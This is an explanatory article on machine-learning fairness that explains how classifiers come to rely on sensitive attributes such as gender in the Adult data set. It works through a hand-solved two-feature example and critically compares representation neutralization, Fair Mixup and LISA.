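# Neutralising representations and learning bias-invariant features to keep classifiers from using sensitive attributes

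## How a classifier comes to rely on a sensitive attribute

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples and pick up whatever regularities help to predict the label, including unwanted ones. If most of the high earners in the training data are men, then being a man is evidence of a high income, and a classifier trained to predict income will tend to use it. Here gender is a *sensitive attribute*, a property that should not drive the decision. When the unwanted property is not a personal trait, such as the background of a photograph, researchers call it a *bias attribute*. The statistical link between label and attribute in the training data is the *target-bias correlation*.

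A neural classifier has two parts. The *encoder* turns an input into a vector of numbers, the *representation*, written z. The *classification head*, which is the last layer or last few layers, turns z into a prediction. Where to divide the network is partly a matter of choice. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) divide a three-layer network for tabular data after its first layer, and an image network after its convolutional layers. The division matters because people who want to stop a classifier from relying on gender disagree about whether to change the encoder, the head or the data.

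### Income and gender in the Adult data

The Adult data set is the standard example of how this problem arises. It holds answers to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists 48,842 people in it, 32,650 men and 16,192 women, with columns including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 32% of the men and about 12% of the women do, according to *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024).

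Deleting the gender column does not stop a classifier from treating men and women differently, because other columns also indicate gender. One column, for example, records a person's place in the household, and its values include "husband" and "wife". In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a logistic regression and a small neural network without the gender column. They used *standard training*, which minimises the average loss over all samples (also called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). Both models still predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by about 19 percentage points. Le Quy and colleagues add that removing every column correlated with the sensitive attribute might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data.

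So the information enters the network even if nobody puts it there on purpose. Much of the later disagreement concerns the difference between encoding an attribute and using it. Features *encode* an attribute if one can predict the attribute from them, while a head *uses* the attribute if its decisions depend on it. To test for encoding, researchers freeze the features and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the attribute from them.

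Du and colleagues used the Adult dataset to test whether a network's representations encode gender and whether its classification head uses it. They projected the representations of 500 people onto a plane and found the men mostly at the lower left and the women mostly at the upper right, although nobody had trained the network to tell them apart. They then fitted two linear models to the same features, one predicting gender and one imitating the head's income decisions, and measured the cosine of the angle between the "male" and "high income" directions. It was 0.272, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. After they retrained only the head, on averaged (*neutralised*) representations, the cosine fell to 0.075. This measure is rough, because two random directions in the 50-dimensional feature space already have a cosine of around 0.1 in size, and a linear model only approximates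 a multi-layer head. Still, the encoder was the same before and after retraining, so any change was in the head.

In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) used probes to recover gender from the features of networks trained on the Adult dataset, where guessing gives 50% balanced accuracy. With standard training, a linear probe reached 71.7% and a probe with two hidden layers reached 79.1%. With DRAlign, a method that aligns a network's intermediate layers across the two genders, the same probes reached 72.1% and 79.7%. Yet the difference between men and women in the rate of predicted high incomes was 0.7 points with DRAlign, down from 19.4 with standard training, so a probe's accuracy can't tell us how the classifier's head will use the features.

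That fits a diagnosis common in recent work. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learn both the relevant and the spurious features, but rely too heavily on the spurious ones in the last layer.

### Groups and measures

A *group* is the set of all samples with the same label and sensitive attribute. Adult has four: more than 20,000 low-earning men, about 14,000 low-earning women, about 10,000 high-earning men, and fewer than 2,000 high-earning women.

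*Bias-aligned* samples follow the target-bias correlation and *bias-conflicting* samples go against it. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms for data in which the attribute almost determines the label, such as images of digits where nearly every 7 has the same colour. The terms fit the Adult dataset less well, because its largest group, low-earning men, goes against the rule "men earn a lot".

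*Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed that it can be far below average accuracy. With standard training, their networks reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI (data sets described below), but worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. All three networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so the failure appeared only on new samples.

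Two further measures compare people by attribute. The *demographic parity ratio* is the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group, so 1 means parity. ("Group" here means everyone who shares an attribute value, whatever their label.) In US practice, the ratio should be at least four fifths, a rule that Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trace to a California employment commission in 1971. One can also compute the ratio from the true labels, which on Adult gives 12% over 32%, or about 0.38. Besse and colleagues argue that a classifier's ratio should at the very least not fall below the ratio in the data, because that would make the existing inequality worse.

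The *equalised-odds gap* uses the true labels. It consists of two differences between men and women, both of which should be 0: one in the true-positive rate (the share of actual high earners whom the classifier labels correctly) and one in the false-positive rate (the share of actual low earners whom it labels as high earners).

How one combines the two differences matters more than it seems to. Du and colleagues added them with their signs:

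(TPR of women − TPR of men) + (FPR of women − FPR of men)

When a fairness measure adds the signed differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, errors of opposite sign can cancel. Rivas and Frank constructed a case, for a different purpose, that shows this. Suppose half the men and half the women are high earners, and a classifier labels every man correctly and every woman wrongly. The true-positive difference (women minus men) is −1 and the false-positive difference is +1, so the signed sum is a perfect 0. The demographic parity ratio is also a perfect 1, since half of each gender gets the favourable prediction. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute values instead, which gives this classifier a score of 2, the worst possible. The "average odds difference" that auditors use, as *Access Denied* (2025) defines it, averages the same two signed differences, so they can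 cancel there too.

Adding the differences between groups in the two rates does little harm for a classifier with standard training, because both rates are usually lower for the disadvantaged group and the differences have the same sign. After a correction, the differences may partly cancel, because the correction may overshoot on one rate and undershoot on the other. On a medical data set, Du and colleagues report an improvement from −0.210 to −0.099. The improvement may well be real, but the sum alone cannot distinguish two small gaps from two larger ones with opposite signs.

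### A two-feature example

A model small enough to solve by hand can show how a classifier comes to rely on a sensitive attribute. The model is invented for illustration and is not taken from a published paper or fitted to data. Each of the rival remedies can be worked through on it.

The label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, equally often, and they agree 90% of the time. The encoder outputs two features:

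z = (y + noise, 3a)

where the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first feature is a blurred view of the label. The second is the attribute, perfectly sharp.

Take a linear head that computes the score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ and predicts its sign, and choose the weights by least squares, so that the average of (y − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂)² is as small as possible. Five averages are needed. The average of z₁² is 2, half of it from the label and half from the noise. The average of z₂² is 9. The product ya is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so it averages 0.8, and the averages of z₁z₂ and of z₂y are both 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The average of z₁y is 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

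2w₁ + 2.4w₂ = 1

2.4w₁ + 9w₂ = 2.4

with the solution w₁ = 0.265 and w₂ = 0.196. Since the second feature is 3a, the attribute enters the score with a weight of 0.588, more than twice the weight on the label's own signal.

For a bias-aligned sample, the two terms have the same sign, so the head is wrong only when noise exceeds 3.22 standard deviations in the wrong direction, and it is right 99.9% of the time. For a bias-conflicting sample, the terms have opposite signs and the attribute term outweighs the label term, so the head is right only when noise exceeds 1.22 standard deviations in the direction of the correct label, which happens 11.1% of the time. A head that ignores the second feature and predicts the sign of z₁ is right whenever noise does not flip that sign, which is 84.1% of the time in every group.

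| | Standard (least-squares) head | First-feature head |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, bias-aligned samples | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, bias-conflicting samples (worst group) | 11.1% | 84.1% |
| True-positive gap between attribute values | 88.9 points | 0 |
| False-positive gap between attribute values | 88.9 points | 0 |
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.01 | 0.29 |

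Anyone who looks only at the first row will pick the standard head, because its overall accuracy is seven points higher. It gains those points by relying on the pattern, which makes it wrong about nearly nine in ten of the people who don't fit it.

Both heads take the same representation as input, and a probe would recover the attribute from it perfectly, so the heads differ only in how they use it. Deleting the second feature would still leave the attribute partly encoded, because the label and attribute are correlated and so the sign of z₁ alone matches the attribute 77.3% of the time.

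The head relies on the attribute because of the noise. Without noise, the same equations give weights of 1 and 0, so the head ignores the attribute even though the correlation is as strong as before. Nam and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They coloured images of digits so that colour and digit agreed in 99% of the training samples. A network trained to read the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to identify the colour instead, it scored 99.97%, and the correlation with the digit did not reduce its accuracy. They concluded that a bias hurts accuracy only when it is easier to learn than the target.

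The factor of 3 does not affect the least-squares predictions, because the weight shrinks to compensate, but it makes the attribute the larger part of the vector, which matters for any method that uses distances between representations. A head trained with the logistic loss, which is closer to what real networks use, would fail in the same way but less severely than the least-squares head, with 98.2% accuracy on bias-aligned samples, 46.1% on bias-conflicting ones and 93.0% overall.

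### Why the fairness measures conflict

The first-feature head treats all four groups alike and has no equalised-odds gap. But it gives the favourable prediction to 77.3% of people with a = +1 and 22.7% of people with a = −1, a ratio of 0.29, far below four fifths. A flawless classifier would reproduce the labels, giving the favourable prediction to 90% and 10% respectively, a ratio of 0.11. The first-feature head has a higher ratio only because it makes mistakes.

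Rivas and Frank give the identity behind this. Write π for the share of actual positives, the *base rate*, and use men and women for the two attribute values. Then the difference in favourable predictions, men minus women, equals

π(men) × TPR gap + (1 − π(men)) × FPR gap + (π(men) − π(women)) × (TPR of women − FPR of women)

If both error-rate gaps are zero, only the last term remains. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier is useless, meaning that it favours women who are actual negatives as often as women who are actual positives. In the two-feature example, this term is 0.8 × 0.683, or about 55 points, which is the full difference between 77.3% and 22.7%.

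Forcing parity also reduces accuracy. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a bound by Zhao and Gordon, which states that the error rates for the two attribute values must sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. With base rates of 90% and 10%, exact parity means an average error of at least 40% across the two groups, however good the features are. On Adult, the base-rate gap is 19.8 points, so the minimum average error under exact parity is about 10%.

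In practice, DRAlign cut the parity gap on Adult from 19.4 points to 0.7 but raised the true-positive gap from 9.3 points to 34.2. By the identity above, the true-positive gap must now favour women. This also qualifies the lesson from the probes, because the head's use of gender changed but may not have stopped. The head may be using gender in the opposite direction to offset the difference in base rates.

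Rivas and Frank observed the reversal when they trained on slightly perturbed inputs and capped the parity gap. With a middling cap, the neural network's true-positive gap went from 8.7 points in favour of men to 8.7 in favour of women. The exact cap at which the gap changed direction is uncertain, because there were only three runs and their results were spread over about five points, but tighter caps moved the average further in women's favour. In the logistic regression, most of the gain in parity came from men receiving fewer favourable predictions (down 8.4 points), and very little came from women receiving more (up 1.0).

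FairSplit, Shkabrii and colleagues' method, divides the features into a part for prediction and a part that absorbs the sensitive attribute. On Adult they report small gaps in both parity (1.0) and equalised odds (8.3), seemingly despite the conflict. By the identity, however, gaps this small mean that the true-positive rate for women can exceed their false-positive rate by no more than about 18 points, so at the usual threshold the classifier barely separates high-earning women from low-earning ones. They do mention that scores on Adult cluster below 0.5. Their accuracy measure, average precision, does not depend on a threshold and so does not reflect the problem.

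The choice of measure is only partly technical. Equalised odds assumes the recorded labels are correct, so if they reflect past discrimination, a classifier can satisfy it perfectly and still pass the discrimination on. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a well-founded difference between groups from an unjust one.

### The recurring data sets

Six data sets turn up again and again in this literature:

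- Adult: survey records; predict an income above $50,000; the sensitive attribute is usually gender.
- MEPS: a US survey of medical spending; predict whether a person makes heavy use of medical care; Du and colleagues compare white and non-white people.
- CelebA: some 200,000 photographs of celebrities; the sensitive attribute is usually gender, but the target varies.
- Waterbirds: photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water; predict waterbird or landbird; the background is the bias attribute. Of 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.
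- CivilComments: online comments; predict whether a comment is toxic; the bias attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity such as a race or religion.
- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences; predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither; the bias attribute is the presence of negation words, which go with contradiction.

Papers use CelebA for different prediction tasks. Du and colleagues predict wavy hair, Sagawa and colleagues predict blond hair (with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images), and Shkabrii and colleagues predict whether the annotators found a face attractive. Each task involves different correlations, so CelebA figures from different papers often can't be compared.

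### Four places to intervene

There are four main views on how to stop a classifier from relying on a sensitive attribute. One is to keep the encoder fixed and retrain the head on neutralised representations, so that the attribute no longer helps it predict the label. Another is to train the encoder contrastively, pulling together samples that share a label but differ in the attribute, so that the features no longer separate the groups. A third is to use projection to remove the directions in feature space that encode the attribute. Finally, some researchers hold that most of the benefit comes from balanced data, whichever part of the network is retrained on it.

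## The case for correcting only the classification head

Du and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) argue that features need no cleaning if the head can learn to ignore the sensitive attribute. They point out that cleaning is hard to do completely and can destroy information that the task needs. In *Fairness via Adversarial Attribute Neighbourhood Robust Learning*, Qi, Ardeshir and colleagues (2022) note that practitioners often train only a new head on top of a large pretrained encoder, and that retraining the encoder to make it fairer takes a lot of time and computation.

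Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, on UrbanCars, a set of vehicle images in which both the background and a second object correlate with the class. A plain linear head on the untouched features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. With three methods that first remove suspected bias from the features, the same kind of head reached only 3.2%, 8.1% and 11.3%. Two of these methods were also tested with the two true bias attributes specified, and they still reached only 17.7% and 21.0%.

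Mertia and colleagues learn a linear map, apply it to the features and fit a linear head on the result, which reaches 81.2%. Although this method changes the features, a linear map followed by a linear head amounts to a single linear head on the original features, apart from any rescaling in between. So the original features were probably good enough, and the plain head had learned the wrong weights.

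### How representation neutralization works

Du and colleagues call their method Representation Neutralization for Fairness (RNF). It builds on *mixup*, a technique for training a network on weighted averages of pairs of samples. The steps are:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way. This network is the *teacher*.
2. Freeze its encoder, so that only the head can change.
3. Pair each sample with a random one that has the same label but the other attribute value, for example a high-earning man with a high-earning woman.
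4. Average the two representations, z₁ and z₂, and the teacher's two predictions, p₁ and p₂.
5. Train the head to output the averaged prediction when its input is the averaged representation.

Writing c(z) for the head's predicted probabilities, the main loss is

L_main = (c(½z₁ + ½z₂) − (½p₁ + ½p₂))²

The idea is that the average of one man's and one woman's representations contains as much "male" as "female" information, whatever the label, so the head can't use gender to fit the label.

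Du and colleagues soften the predictions p₁ and p₂ by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. If the raw score for "high income" is 4 higher than the other, the teacher's probability for that class is 98% at T = 1, 88% at T = 2 and 69% at T = 5. They used T = 2 for Adult and CelebA and T = 5 for MEPS to discourage overconfident predictions.

Training the new head on the teacher's predictions instead of the labels can pass on the teacher's mistakes. For example, if the teacher gives one high-earning man a 60% chance of a high income and one high-earning woman 20%, the target for the average of their representations is 40%. The head then learns to classify the midpoint between two high earners as a low earner.

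A second loss covers the ground between the midpoint and the two real samples. It penalises the head for changing its output as the mixture moves towards one of them:

L_smooth = Σ |c(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) − c(½z₁ + ½z₂)|, summed over λ = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

The total loss is L_main + αL_smooth, where α sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In the notes to their public code, Du and colleagues recommend an α between 0 and 0.035 on MEPS.

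Once the new head is ready, it replaces the teacher's head. When the classifier is in use, each new person's representation goes into the head unchanged, without any averaging. The method needs the sensitive attribute only during training, and one version uses guessed values when the attribute wasn't recorded.

### Neutralisation in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, a representation is z = (y + noise, 3a), and the standard head has weights of 0.265 and 0.196. If we average the representations of two samples with the same label and opposite attributes, the second feature is always (3 − 3)/2 = 0. The first feature is still the label plus noise, but averaging two independent noise terms halves the noise variance, so the feature's mean square falls from 2 to 1.5.

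For simplicity, this example fits the head to the labels rather than to the teacher's predictions. Least squares then gives the first feature a weight of 1/1.5 = 0.667, but it does not determine the second weight, because the second feature is always zero. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error changes with it, and changing the second weight has no effect on the error, so that weight stays at its initial value.

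| Head | w₁ | w₂ | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.265 | 0.196 | 99.9% | 11.1% | 91% |
| Retrained, w₂ starting at the teacher's value | 0.667 | 0.196 | 97.0% | 54.7% | 92.8% |
| Retrained, w₂ starting at zero | 0.667 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If the head's weight on the attribute starts at zero, neutralisation works perfectly and every group reaches 84.1%. If it starts at the teacher's value, accuracy on bias-conflicting samples improves a great deal, but only because the label's signal has grown stronger, while the attribute counts for exactly as much as before. A freshly initialised head would keep its random weight, which is usually small and could favour either attribute value.

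Fitting to the teacher's predictions, as RNF does, makes the head's starting weights matter even more. If a linear head outputs plain scores, its score for the average of two representations equals the average of their scores. The teacher's head therefore fits every averaged pair exactly and the main loss is zero, so a head that starts from the teacher's weights doesn't change, and accuracy on bias-conflicting samples stays at 11.1%. Real heads convert scores into probabilities and soften them, so the fit is no longer exact, but the second feature of every average is still zero and its weight still gets no gradient.

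The smoothness penalty is what removes the remainder. For a linear head, moving from the midpoint to a mixture with proportion λ changes the score by

(2λ − 1)(3w₂a + w₁d)

where d is half the difference between the two noise terms. Averaged over the noise, the size of this change is smallest when w₂ = 0, whatever w₁ is. Since the main loss has no opinion on w₂, any α above zero will eventually bring w₂ to zero. The penalty also pulls down the useful weight a little, because it treats noise and attribute alike. At α = 0.035, w₁ settles at 0.653 instead of 0.667, which changes no decisions. Only at an α of about 1.8 does w₁ reach zero as well, and then the head gives everyone the same score.

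Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would also eventually remove w₂, since nothing counteracts the shrinkage, but it is slow. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, both common settings, 20 passes through the MEPS training data in batches of 64 would shrink w₂ by only about 3.5%.

The head's starting weights therefore matter a lot, but Du and colleagues don't specify them in the main text or the appendix. They mostly write that they "re-train" the head, but in one place they write that they "further train" it, which suggests that they continue from the teacher's weights. If so, the smoothness penalty is essential, and at α = 0, the lower end of their recommended range, the example's head keeps using the attribute.

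### What the theorem assumes

Du and colleagues also offer a theorem, which bounds the difference between the average loss on men and the average loss on women. In simplified notation, it is

difference in loss ≤ δ(Kg + M)

Here M is the largest possible loss on a single sample, and g is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the features, evaluated at the midpoints. The main premises are that the teacher's predictions for the man and the woman in a pair differ by at most δ, and that the distance between their features is at most K times the difference between their predictions.

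The proof is short. Replacing one person's soft label with the other's changes the loss by at most δM. Once both have the same target, one can expand the loss around the midpoint of their features. The second-order terms cancel, and what remains is the gradient times the distance between the features, which is at most Kδg. (Du and colleagues drop the terms beyond the second order.)

The problem with δ is that the proof covers everyone only if the men and women can be matched so that the teacher gives both people in each pair nearly the same prediction. This requires the teacher's predictions to have nearly the same distribution for both genders, which is close to demographic parity. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gap after retraining if the teacher's gap was already small.

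The bound is of little use when the teacher is biased. In the two-feature example with a logistic teacher, the median predicted probability is about 98% for people with a = +1 and about 2% for people with a = −1, so δ is at least 0.96. The bound is then at least 0.96M, which is at best slightly tighter than the limit of M that holds for the difference between any two average losses between 0 and M.

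The premise about distances is stranger still, because it implies that two people with the same prediction have identical features. In the example, a person with a = −1 can get the same prediction as someone with a = +1 by having a higher first feature, yet their second features differ by 6, so no finite K satisfies the premise for this pair. The premise should also fail for any encoder that keeps information about gender beyond what the prediction reflects, which is the kind of encoder RNF is meant to handle.

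Even if the theorem's premises were acceptable, it would bound the wrong quantity. Its loss compares the head's predictions with the teacher's soft predictions, so a head can do well by copying the teacher, including its bias. The loss also averages over everyone with the same attribute value. In the two-feature example, the two attribute values are mirror images, so the standard head has the same average loss on both even though it misclassifies nearly nine in ten bias-conflicting samples.

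A guarantee is more useful if it ties the head's behaviour to a measurable property of the features. Shkabrii and colleagues prove such a guarantee for FairSplit, bounding the demographic parity gap of a linear head by the linear dependence between its input features and the attribute. But this bound is a reason to change the features, which Du and colleagues want to avoid.

None of this shows that RNF fails. It means that the case for it has to rest on experiments.

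### Averages and real inputs

In the example, a single feature encodes the attribute, and averaging cancels it. Networks may encode gender less simply. Suppose two features u and v are each +1 or −1 at random, but have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. Neither feature alone reveals anything about gender, and no linear probe could find it, but the product uv is always +1 for men and −1 for women.

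Averaging a man and a woman now gives one of four points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The product is zero at all four, so the averages are free of gender here too. This is true however the encoder represents gender, because every average comes from one man and one woman.

Real people, however, are represented by the corners, (1, 1), (1, −1) and so on, which lie outside the region that the averages span. A flexible head can fit the averages perfectly and still compute uv at the corners. If it learned to do this from the teacher, the main loss does not penalise it, for the same reason as in the linear case.

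The smoothness penalty also helps here. A head that computes uv changes its output steadily from 0 to 1 between the midpoint (0, 1) and the man at (1, 1), and the penalty discourages that change. But Du and colleagues' largest λ is 0.9, so the head never trains on a real person's representation, only on mixtures up to 90% of the way there. This makes no difference for a linear head, because what holds up to 0.9 also holds up to 1. A head with several layers could in principle still behave differently over the last 10%. Comparing heads of different depth gives a hint of whether this happens in practice.

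### What the experiments found

Du and colleagues tested RNF on three of the standard data sets, with 33,120 training samples from Adult, 11,362 from MEPS and 194,599 from CelebA. They used a network with 50 units in each hidden layer for the tabular data and ResNet-18 for the images. In both networks, the last two layers formed the head.

Each sample's partner came from the same batch, which held 64 people for the tabular data and 390 for the images. High-earning women are about 4% of the Adult data, so a batch of 64 contains two or three of them on average, compared with about 13 high-earning men. The men therefore share the same few partners, and they have none if the batch contains no high-earning women.

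Besides standard training, there were two rivals:

- In *adversarial training*, a second classifier tries to predict the attribute from the features while the encoder learns to defeat it.
- *Equalised-odds regularisation* adds the equalised-odds gap directly to the loss.

Both methods use the recorded sensitive attribute. Du and colleagues varied the strength of each method, averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds, and plotted fairness against accuracy.

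With recorded attributes, RNF did about as well on the equalised-odds gap as equalised-odds regularisation, which did little to improve demographic parity. Adversarial training also reduced the gaps but lost more accuracy and was unstable, especially on images. RNF performed about 10% better on average with recorded attributes than with guessed ones.

The exact figures in the published tables come from the version with guessed attributes, so they probably understate how well the method can work when the attribute is known. The last column is Du and colleagues' signed equalised-odds sum, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel.

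| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Signed odds sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | Standard training | 86.2% | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| MEPS | RNF | 83.9% | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| MEPS | RNF, last layer only | 83.7% | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| MEPS | RNF on an encoder trained with equalised-odds regularisation | 83.4% | 0.980 | −0.049 |
| MEPS | RNF on an adversarially trained encoder | 82.6% | 0.971 | −0.085 |
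| CelebA | RNF | 66.8% | 0.836 | −0.290 |
| CelebA | RNF, last layer only | 64.1% | 0.966 | −0.052 |

On MEPS, RNF closes most of the parity gap but lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. This was not a hard case, because standard training already satisfied the four-fifths rule there.

Retraining only the last layer makes little difference on MEPS. The parity ratio rises by 0.007, close to the standard deviation of 0.006 that Du and colleagues found when they repeated a tabular experiment with five seeds. On CelebA the change is large. The ratio rises from 0.836 to 0.966, while accuracy falls by a further 2.7 points. This fits the worry about flexible heads, since a single layer can't bend between the mixtures and the real inputs. It could also be because the features just before the last layer are easier to separate into label and attribute, or because a head with fewer weights has less room to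 fit anything, including the label.

The results for combining RNF with a cleaned encoder are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues conclude that RNF complements such encoders, because both combinations have better fairness figures than RNF alone. But both also have lower accuracy, and each row is a single point on a trade-off curve. Raising α in plain RNF would also improve fairness and reduce accuracy, so showing that the benefits of the two methods add up would require a comparison at equal accuracy. Still, the combination with equalised-odds regularisation halves the odds sum while lowering accuracy by only half a point, which at least looks like a good trade-off.

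The main evidence for why RNF works is the fall in cosine similarity described earlier, from 0.272 to 0.075. The two-feature example suggests another reason to be cautious about this evidence. In that example, the attribute's direction is (0, 1), and its cosine with the standard head's weights is 0.60. After retraining from the teacher's value of w₂, the cosine falls to 0.28 only because the weight on the label has grown, while the weight on the attribute hasn't changed. Du and colleagues' drop is proportionally larger, but a falling cosine alone doesn't establish that the head has unlearned gender.

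### A rival team's results

Qi and colleagues reran RNF with the same types of network and measured worst-group accuracy, which Du and colleagues had not reported. Over five runs with the Adam optimiser, they found:

| | MEPS | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.8% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| RNF | 31.9% | 58.9% | 50.2% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, head only | 33.1% | 59.8% | 55.8% |
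| Qi and colleagues' method, whole network | 35.2% | 68.1% | 66.4% |

RNF helped by nearly ten points on CelebA and five on Adult, but it slightly hurt the worst group on MEPS, where its fairness figures look best. In these experiments, RNF gave no valid result with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

Their method also uses pairs with the same label and different attributes, but it doesn't average them. It gives more weight to samples whose representations resemble those of the other attribute value, and it gives each of the four groups the same total weight. With the encoder frozen, this head beats RNF on all three data sets, though only by about a point on MEPS and Adult. This supports the claim that a head can be corrected on biased features, but suggests that averaging isn't the best way to do it. Retraining the whole network gives much larger gains on Adult and CelebA,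 which is evidence against leaving the encoder unchanged.

These results come from a competing team and may understate how well RNF works. Qi and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 0.0004, whereas the range Du and colleagues recommend for MEPS goes up to 0.035, nearly 90 times as high. Unless the two teams scaled the loss differently, RNF ran with almost no smoothness penalty. In the two-feature example, that penalty is what removes the attribute from a head that starts with the teacher's weights.

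### Fair Mixup and LISA

Two other methods that are easy to confuse with RNF also interpolate between groups. Both train the whole network, so they do not test the claim that correcting the head is enough, but they show which parts of RNF matter.

Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, keep the ordinary classification loss on real samples and use mixtures only for a penalty. Let μ(t) be the average prediction over all mixtures tx₀ + (1 − t)x₁ of a person x₀ from one group and a person x₁ from the other. As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixtures turn from one group into the other, and the penalty is the total movement of μ along the way:

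R = ∫ |dμ/dt| dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

The parity gap in average predictions is |μ(1) − μ(0)|, the distance between the two ends, so it cannot exceed R. For equalised odds, the penalty is the sum of the same penalty computed separately for each label.

RNF's smoothness penalty resembles Fair Mixup's, but RNF applies it to each pair, while Fair Mixup averages over all pairs before measuring the change. Fair Mixup's penalty can therefore be zero even when a network treats individuals very differently, as long as the differences cancel out. Chuang and Mroueh mention a related weakness. Suppose a classifier gives 60% of one group a score of 1 and the rest 0, and gives everyone in the other group 0.6. The average scores are equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier accepts 60% of the first group and all of the second.

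The choice between the two versions of the penalty matters more than the interpolation. With a linear head on the two-feature example, μ changes at a constant rate, so R equals the gap between the averages and the interpolation adds nothing. The parity version is |1.6w₁ + 6w₂|, which is zero when w₂ = −0.267w₁, so at full strength it makes the head use the attribute in reverse. Accuracy rises to 96.4% on bias-conflicting samples but drops to 57.9% on bias-aligned ones, and overall accuracy is 61.8%. The equalised-odds version compares only people with the same label, as RNF does. It is zero when w₂ = 0, and every group then reaches 84.1% accuracy.

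Fair Mixup's path between groups can help when the network is not linear. On Adult, penalising the gap directly worked better than Fair Mixup on the training data, but on new data Fair Mixup gave a better trade-off between precision and demographic parity, and a slightly better one between precision and equalised odds. Chuang and Mroueh found further improvements on CelebA when they mixed representations inside the network instead of raw images, since a blend of two photographs may not look like a real one.

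*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) tests which components of Fair Mixup help keep predictions well calibrated across many intersecting demographic groups. Training on interpolated points improved calibration. Balancing the data by minority-group membership and adding the fairness penalty both made it worse than the baseline. Fair Mixup reduced calibration violations only when it optimised for one group at a time, as in its original design.

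LISA, the other method, has no fairness penalty. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a network directly on mixtures of two samples, mixing the recorded labels in the same proportion. The two samples have either the same label and different attributes, as in RNF, or the same attribute and different labels. The second kind of pair teaches the network that the prediction should change while the attribute stays fixed, and they find it slightly more useful than the first when the attribute and the label are strongly correlated.

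LISA also draws the proportion λ at random for each mixture, whereas RNF's main loss fixes it at one half. Random proportions solve the problem with the starting weight. In the two-feature example, the second feature of a same-label mixture is 3a(2λ − 1). This is rarely zero, and if λ is as likely to fall above one half as below, it has no correlation with the label. The least-squares solution for the second weight is then uniquely zero, and training will reach it from any starting point without a smoothness penalty.

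Yao and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Giving small groups more weight | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Mixup of random pairs, with small groups given more weight | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA is the best of the four methods on each data set, but giving small groups more weight achieves most of the gain. For normally distributed features and a strong enough correlation, LISA also provably has a lower worst-group error than standard training or ordinary mixup when there is enough data. The proof does not compare LISA with reweighting, the more serious competitor.

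Choosing pairs by label and attribute changes how often each group appears in training, even without mixing. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, ran the missing control by selecting pairs with the same rules but leaving the samples unmixed. On Waterbirds, the best rule with mixing did no better than sampling all four groups equally. On all five data sets, resampling explained some or all of the gain. But on a set of yearbook portraits from different periods, mixing portraits with the same label helped even though that rule doesn't change the sampling, and combining it with balanced sampling gave the best result.

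The same doubt applies to RNF. Each of its pairs contains one man and one woman with the same label, so the pairing alone balances gender within each label, much as the balanced data does in last-layer retraining. Du and colleagues did not train a head on the same pairs without averaging their representations, so their experiments can't separate the effect of neutralisation from that of balance.

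## The case for training the encoder contrastively

A classification head can use a sensitive attribute only if its input features contain information about that attribute. Supporters of contrastive training therefore want to train the encoder to place samples with the same label close together, whatever their sensitive attribute. An ordinary head trained on such features would have no attribute information to use.

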